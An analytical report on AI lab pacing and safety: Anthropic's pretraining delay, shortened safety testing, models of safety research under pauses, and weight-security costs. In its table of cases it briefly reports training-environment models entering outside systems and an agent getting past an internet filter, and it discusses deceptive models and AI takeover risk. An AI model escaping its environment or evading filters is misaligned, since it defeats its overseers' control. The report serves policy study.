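Over recent months, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. These moves could slow Anthropic's progress more than the delay does, since the delay may end in January and the staff aren't due to go back.

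Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between a third and two-thirds of a two-to-four-month lead over American rivals, and about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead over a Chinese company. That fifth is close to the quarter Amodei used in his 2025 example.

The real loss is probably smaller, because the company keeps using its chips. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter there suspected "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be dangerous, since an employee would probably expose it.

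One commenter thinks Anthropic can now risk waiting because Chinese companies find distillation harder and have started to fall behind, and because OpenAI lost about as much time to its own troubles that autumn. If so, a longer lead made Anthropic more cautious, as the argument about theft predicts. But this is only an outsider's guess, and OpenAI's delay would explain the decision just as well, since Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing ground to a nearest rival that had also lost six weeks.

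thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. If the delay pushed all of its later growth back by six weeks, and growth continued at that rate, its revenue on any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. This estimate is probably too high, since some growth comes from models already on sale. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford the loss.

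Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, a major index, was adding the company that day, so some of the rise came from funds that had to buy the shares.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers are better at catching misuse, and that some launches slipped as a result. Amodei described "costly delays" in launching models both commercially and internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

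But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These are the same model, but the Mythos version has looser safeguards on biology and cyberattacks. The hold presumably applies to something newer. In September, thezvi had suggested that Anthropic hold back its strongest new models until the end of the year, with some exceptions, but Anthropic waited about six weeks.

The other step is the 14-day wait. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify for the exemption. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

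### Tests that got shorter

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months, but it didn't give every later model that long. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024. Employees received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. It unveiled GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference.

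Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups now had days for safety testing that used to take months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Axios reported that in 2026 outside testers still faced limits on their access in the days before a release.

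These reports are some of the best real-world evidence that a shorter lead means less testing, because they compare the same company at two different times. OpenAI was more than a year ahead with GPT-4 and tested it for months. By the time of GPT-4o, Claude 3 had passed GPT-4 by some measures, and OpenAI tested for a week. But ChatGPT had also turned OpenAI into a large business with customers to keep, and GPT-4o was a smaller improvement in ability than GPT-4 had been, so it arguably needed less testing. The rival that caught up was American, and nobody has suggested that it did so by stealing OpenAI's secrets.

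Developers have also released models soon after their rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025. Training a large model from scratch takes longer than 23 days, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5.2 well under way and chosen when to finish. It is unclear whether it shortened any tests to do so.

Anthropic is also a counterexample. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third, ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 became the first such model in May 2025, because testers found that it might help novices make biological weapons.

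Anthropic released the model with the third-level protections and with general capability thresholds for the fourth level, but without the detailed warning tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had revised it in October 2024. Instead of changing the promise, Anthropic could have finished the tests before release, delaying the model if necessary.

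### Counting the cases

The table puts the same questions to each case in which a company held something back.

| Case | Ahead at the time? | Held back for | Why | Use of the time | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022–23 | Probably not | About 7 months | Fear of starting a race | Internal safety tests | The chance to launch before ChatGPT |
| OpenAI: GPT-4, 2022–23 | Yes, by more than a year | About 7 months | Planned testing | Outside experts, safety training | Little |
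| Anthropic: Mythos, 2026 | Yes, by months | 4 months (general release) | Skill at cyberattacks | Cyber safeguards; partners secured their systems | Its public lead, for over 5 weeks |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Probably, with Astra unreleased | 2 weeks; longer for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face | Tighter controls | Little |
| Anthropic: training environments, summer 2026 | Level or slightly behind | Several weeks | Models entered outside systems | Unclear | Unclear |
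| OpenAI: models using tools, September 2026 | Perhaps internally | Weeks | Agent got past an internet filter | Extra safeguards | Ground to rivals, by its own account |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Perhaps internally | Shelved | Bad results in internal tests | Unclear | An October release |
| Meta: Muse, 2026 | No | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: general releases, autumn 2026 | Yes | Until classifiers improve | Weak protection against misuse | Better classifiers | "Costly delays" |
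| Anthropic: next model's pretraining, 2026–27 | Yes | At least 6 weeks | Planned, by its own account | Security of weights, alignment | Too early to tell |

In five of the ten cases, a company acted without an accident or a failed test forcing it to. With the first Claude, GPT-4, Mythos and Anthropic's hold on general releases, the company held back a finished model while its researchers kept working. Only the fifth, Anthropic's pretraining delay in the last weeks of 2026, slowed the building of a more capable model.

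Three of the other pauses followed accidents, one came after GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, and Meta's reasons for pausing are too vague to classify. So the companies have stopped training mainly when something went wrong, and usually for a few weeks.

Rivals moved ahead during some delays but not others. ChatGPT reached the public before Claude, and GPT-5.5 was on sale while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos. OpenAI kept its lead through the long wait for GPT-4 and lost little in August 2026. The length of the delay doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4 and the first Claude were both delayed about seven months, but only OpenAI started with a long lead.

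No company in these accounts blames a theft for making it hurry. The rivals that overtook another company were American and, as far as anyone knows, used their own models. This is weak evidence against the argument about theft, because nobody has confirmed a theft of closed weights. Leaders have used spare time for safety, but only in small amounts. If American companies had a much longer lead over China and behaved as they have so far, they probably wouldn't use most of the extra time for safety.

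### Amodei's claim about his own company

In his November essay, Amodei writes that "at many points" Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He supports this with his October post, which lists nine decisions from the past year in answer to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints the post and comments on it.

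Anthropic gave up a lead measured in months only in the Mythos decision. Other decisions cost it money. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries. Its filters on dangerous biology also block many harmless questions, and rivals use this to win customers. Anthropic lost political goodwill through several others, such as supporting SB 53, a Californian safety law, and calling for the government to be able to block releases. The list also includes a clash with the Department of War in February 2026, long public risk reports and a gift of stock to a public benefit fund.

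Two of the decisions tend to lengthen the American lead. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and it denies Claude to Chinese companies that could use it to catch up. These decisions may have cost Anthropic revenue, but they don't show what it would do with the time gained.

thezvi accepts that the nine decisions came at a substantial cost and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme. But he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases, in ways that aren't always obvious to the public. He repeated the doubt when the November essay appeared. Sometimes, he wrote, Anthropic does the right thing at a cost, and sometimes it doesn't. Mythos shows why it's hard to separate the motives. Restricting a powerful model also spares its developer from finding enough chips to serve everyone who wants it, and from taking the blame for the first big attack that someone carries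 out with it.

Calvin also had a list, which shows where much of Anthropic's effort went. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team to design its own chips, and heavy use of its compute to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. That fairly answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't support the claim that Anthropic uses its lead for safety. Faster research makes a lead longer, and Anthropic was spending much more on it than on delay.

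thezvi read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic wouldn't pace the frontier alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. He also thought it played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. In the same document, though, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining, which is a modest example of pacing alone. A company selling shares has reasons to make such costs sound small, just as its chief executive has reasons to make them sound large when he writes for critics.

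People inside Anthropic don't agree either. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

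Amodei's claim about revenue is well supported. The main evidence for his claim about the lead is Mythos. The first Claude is an older and less certain example, since Anthropic probably had no lead to give up in 2022. The pretraining delay may become a third if it lasts and rivals gain from it. "Many points" suggests more than three cases in over four years, one of them doubtful and one unfinished.

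### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and Tech Trenches expects that nobody outside will see when it starts. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also complains that outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait. Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will check the wait or publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

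METR, the testing nonprofit, has had the closest look of any outside group. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to three times. It also estimated that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

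The estimate also concerns a model that the public can't use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR based the estimate on a newer internal model, and that the early version of Mythos 5.2 METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomous AI.

A delay is hard to judge by its length alone because companies don't always announce their best models. A six-week pause matters little if a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its rivals' models, but a great deal if a rival has a better, unannounced one. OpenAI had a better model within a week of releasing Astra, and its competitors learned of the stronger model only because OpenAI chose to announce a proof.

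It's also difficult to tell a delay for safety from one that would have happened anyway. Companies postpone models because training fails, chips arrive late or the results disappoint, and safety is a more flattering reason to give. Outsiders can also miss a real safety delay, because a company may spend an extra month on tests without announcing it.

Evaluators embedded in a company could settle some of this, for instance by confirming when pretraining begins, but they would have trouble showing what the company would have done with a shorter lead.

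## What extra months buy, and what tighter security costs

A developer that slows down for safety gains little unless the extra months make its models safer. How much safer they become depends on how strong they are when it slows down, how much compute it moves to safety research, and how much of that research people can speed up. Strong security helps protect those months from theft, but it also slows research.

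### Why a pause might help more now than in 2023

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because it wasn't clear how anyone would use the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or manage much deception, so researchers had little misbehaviour to study. By contrast, he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

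A year or two is roughly two to four times the American lead over China. American companies could get that much time only if Chinese developers slowed down too, either by agreement or because they had less to copy.

Amodei's argument is stronger for research on models than for preparation. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They thought defending AI software against the most capable attackers would take "years of concerted effort". Developers didn't need a deceptive model to start building secure data centres, so a slower 2023 might have left them better prepared, though they could also have started that work without slowing down.

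### What a pause adds to safety knowledge

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that a developer builds up and that makes every later model less dangerous. It starts from the same 18-month period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, as Gan's model of three racing companies. A company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety research. At those shares, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the danger from every later model.

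If the company changes the safety share to s, Gan assumes that its learning speed, relative to normal, becomes

speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

The first half is what the company learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of the share, so quadrupling the share only doubles that half. The table applies the formula to different shares.

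| Compute for safety research | Learning speed | Time to halve later danger | Later danger left after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 16.1 months | 60% |
| 5% (usual share) | 1.0 | 8.0 months | 36% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 5.0 months | 19% |
| 55% (adding all capability research compute) | 2.2 | 3.7 months | 11% |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.9 months | 6% |

Increasing safety compute twentyfold speeds up learning less than threefold, so compute is a poor substitute for lost months. Suppose a company plans to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety during a 12-month pause, and a theft cuts the pause to eight months. To learn as much in eight months as it would have in 12, the company would have to use about 74 per cent of its compute for safety.

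Gan chose these inputs rather than measuring them. He set the 8.3 per cent so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, the reduction the AI Futures Project guesses strict outside risk assessment would achieve. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, a few extra months may not be enough. He calculates that keeping the danger below about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies would require enough safety knowledge to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17.2 months even if all compute went to safety. Gan allows 18 months of development plus a 12-month delay, so no plan can meet the target if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes. That minimum would rise to 70 per cent if the companies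 could delay by only 6.5 months, and to 84 per cent if theft then cut the delay to 2.5 months.

A pause also lowers the risk much less if the company doesn't use it for safety. In his paper on agreements, Gan puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80 per cent when two countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers his estimate to 71 per cent if the leader gives all its compute to customers, and to 29 per cent if it moves its research compute into safety. Gan looked for the best start date for the safety pause, which may explain part of the difference.

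The 29 per cent also depends on the optimistic assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes. If the follower carries on until it builds equally capable AI, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent with the pause and 99 per cent without it. In that case the leader's extra months reduce the risk very little, unless the follower adopts the leader's safety methods.

A company can also reduce risk without giving up any of its lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking the extra safety compute from customers, so that new capabilities still arrive on their usual dates. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. Most of the extra safety compute should be used early, because knowledge gained early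 protects every later model. For the same loss of service, the best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

A company that had lost its lead to theft could therefore still improve safety by giving up revenue and moving compute from customers to safety work. But according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that at that level, taking the compute from capability research instead harms customers less, though it uses up some of the lead.

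### When to spend the months

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises two researchers' plan for a careful company with a lead of one to 12 months. The company would keep developing its models until they could automate both AI research and technical safety work. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make those models trustworthy enough to take over the management of AI development. It would keep some of the lead in reserve so that the models could proceed carefully afterwards.

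A company gets more safety work out of each month of a pause if it pauses later, because more capable models speed up that work more. Researchers can also study stronger models. Pausing late makes sense only if the danger before the pause is fairly low, which depends on the company being able to monitor and restrict its models until then. The two researchers say that AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome, because a company with such a short lead doesn't have time to do enough safety work.

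In Gan's calculations for an 18-month period, a 12-month pause works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Waiting helps noticeably only if later models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also loses value. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start is just after month nine, which gives a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

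A pause can also come too late. From about month 16, the company's current model is so dangerous that keeping it for another month adds more risk than the extra knowledge removes.

The period Gan models starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so an early pause in his model is still much later than 2023. His result therefore doesn't contradict Amodei, but it conflicts with the plan to wait for models that can automate safety work, unless those models make safety research much more productive.

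Poor security changes the best time to slow down. If Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, the two researchers think an early, coordinated slowdown by American companies is "basically free", because Chinese developers would slow down with them. The American companies could slow to the speed China would reach by itself and gain more time overall. But they couldn't save that time for a long pause at the end, because spies could copy the strongest model as soon as the pause began.

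### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts possible futures by how much time governments and companies will give to safety, and he gives each plan a rough length. The last column of the table is this report's inference from his descriptions.

| Plan | Who provides the time | How much | What theft would do |
|---|---|---|---|
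| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Little, while the agreement holds |
| B | The American government | 1–3 years | Shorten the time directly |
| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2–9 months | Shorten it or use it up |
| D | Nobody, though a small internal team works on safety with limited compute | Hardly any | Little, because there is no pause to cut short |

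Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, where there is even less will to act. These are one researcher's guesses, but the wide range suggests he thinks willingness to spend time matters a great deal.

The American lead over China, about six and a half months, falls within Plan C's range. A leading company's two-to-four-month lead over its American rivals is also in that range, but barely. Plan B needs a longer lead than the United States usually has, so the government would have to lengthen it first, and a theft of weights could then undo much of that work. Theft matters most in Plans B and C, where somebody wants to use the time and a rival can take it away.

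### Work that takes calendar time

Developers do much of their alignment work in sequence. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a process in which researchers audit a model several times during its development. If they see warning signs, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and try again. Each attempt depends on what they learned from the one before, so they can't run them all at once.

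Suppose one round takes four weeks, two for computing and coding and two for people to work out what the results mean. If AI does the computing and coding ten times faster, the round takes 2.2 weeks, and a six-month pause allows about 12 rounds instead of six or seven. Making the computing and coding instant would add only one more round. Other work, such as searching for software flaws or running standard tests, is easier to divide among thousands of machines running at the same time.

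The two researchers behind the roadmap expect human understanding to become the limit on progress, because a company using smarter AI for safety research would have to hold the AI back until people understood the work well enough to know it was right. Clymer and colleagues similarly advise developers not to let AI systems judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Gan divided the work in a similar way, on a small scale, in his own papers. He used Claude to derive and check algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked all of the output himself.

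Anthropic's 2026 figure covers all of its AI research and METR's covers well-specified tasks, so neither measures how much AI speeds up alignment. Many alignment problems are hard to specify, such as telling whether a model has become more honest or only better at lying. If AI speeds up capability research more than alignment, safety falls further behind every month without a pause, and a pause becomes more valuable.

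### What the highest security levels require

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights. At the first level, a developer can defend itself only against amateurs. According to a talk called *Security*, the third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. Clymer and colleagues think developers will need defences against highly resourced attackers by the time AI could rapidly improve itself to the point of having catastrophic capabilities.

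The highest security levels require equipment that developers can't simply buy. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND's measures included a separate, completely isolated network and special hardware that would decrypt the weights for use without letting them leave. RAND thought the measures could take five years to implement. It also judged that protecting models connected to the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". Anthropic's six-week delay could allow time for only a small part of such a programme.

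Protecting secrets is harder still. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, lists 44 ways an attacker could get at them. A few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation can be enough to reveal one. The report recommends dividing a company into compartments so that few people know a whole method. Its top two security levels could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

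### How isolation slows safety research

Strict security slows capability researchers, but it may slow safety researchers more. Much safety research involves experiments on the newest model, such as trying to get past its safeguards or training it differently to see how it behaves. A secure company has to limit who can run these experiments and which ones are allowed. Researchers may have to wait for approval at each step, and a two-day wait matters more when each experiment depends on the last.

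Isolation makes some safety methods especially awkward. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, and the data they collect can reveal something about the weights, so the company may not let them take it out of the secure network. Researchers may also lose help from the newest model, and they can discuss their results with fewer colleagues. They could use older models outside the network, but those may not behave like the newest one.

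Outside evaluators face the same restrictions and have less influence inside the company. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. They would need access across the company, which compartments are meant to prevent. Testers who already complain about shared connections and usage caps could have to undergo months of vetting and then travel to a secure building. Small groups may have nobody who can pass the vetting or spare the time.

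A company could vet a few outside evaluators and give them access to every compartment, as it would for its own senior staff, but each would then be a valuable target for spies. If security keeps evaluators out, they may be unable to confirm that the company used its protected lead for safety.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for the fifth security level, calls for standards that are "productivity-optimised" and easy to update. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much this security would slow a company's research, so any estimate of the slowdown relies on an assumed figure.

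### A break-even example

Suppose a leading developer is 12 months of work away from a dangerous model. Its Chinese rival is on course to reach the same model 6.5 months later, in month 18.5. Theft would save the rival four months, so it would get there in month 14.5. Strong security would prevent the theft but slow all of the leader's research, including safety research, by a fraction c.

With security, the leader can do 18.5 × (1 − c) months of work before the rival arrives. Without it, the leader can do 14.5. The two are equal when

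c = 4 / 18.5 ≈ 22%

So security is worth having if it reduces research speed by less than 22 per cent. In general, the break-even reduction is the months that security saves divided by the months until the rival would arrive without stealing.

The break-even cost falls to 0.5 / 15, or about 3 per cent, if the leader also has an American competitor three months behind that doesn't steal anything. That competitor arrives in month 15, so preventing the theft gains the leader only half a month. The table shows how much work the leader could do beyond the 12 months it needs to finish the model, measured at its normal speed.

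| Research speed lost to security | Chinese rival only | With an American rival, only the leader tightens security | With an American rival, all American companies tighten security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new security, theft happens | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 0% | 6.5 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 10% | 4.7 months | 1.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 20% | 2.8 months | 0 months | 2.8 months |
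| 30% | 1.0 month | −1.5 months | 1.0 month |

A company that tightens security alone, and slows its work by 10 per cent as a result, loses a month of slack. If every American company tightens security, the leader gains half a month, because its American competitor slows down too. Companies have other reasons to protect their models, including profit, but a common security rule would remove much of the penalty for acting first.

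Anthropic's six-week delay is a rough comparison. If the company in this example were delayed once by six weeks and lost no speed afterward, it would have about 1.6 months of slack, compared with 2.5 if it accepted the theft. That counts the delay as six full weeks of lost work, which probably overstates the loss.

The break-even point depends heavily on what the thief takes and how likely the theft is. If the thief took the finished model and erased the whole 6.5-month lead, security would justify losing up to 35 per cent of research speed when only the Chinese rival matters. But security rarely removes all the danger. If it cut the chance of a theft that erased four months of the lead from 60 to 20 per cent, it would justify losing only about 9 per cent.

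Gan's agreements paper represents better protection of secrets by halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower. In his model, this lengthens the leader's longest safe pause from 12.0 to 15.2 months. If the protection slowed safety research by more than about 21 per cent, the leader would learn less about safety in the longer pause than in the shorter one.

Starting early also prolongs the slowdown that security causes. If the dangerous model were three years away instead of one, security would slow the leader for 42.5 months, and preventing a theft that would cut its lead by four months would justify a slowdown of only about 9 per cent. A developer would prefer to tighten security shortly before it needs to, but RAND estimates that the strictest measures take five years to put in place, which makes that impossible for them. The developer can still build the facilities in advance and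 move its most sensitive work into them later.

A developer that judges tighter security only by its lead could misjudge the effect on safety work. Suppose security slows capability research by 10 per cent and safety research by 30 per cent. The developer finishes its model after 13.3 months, 5.2 months before the Chinese rival, which is about twice the lead it would have after a theft. But a safety team of fixed size, working until the rival arrives, completes only about 13 months of normal work, compared with 14.5 without the security.
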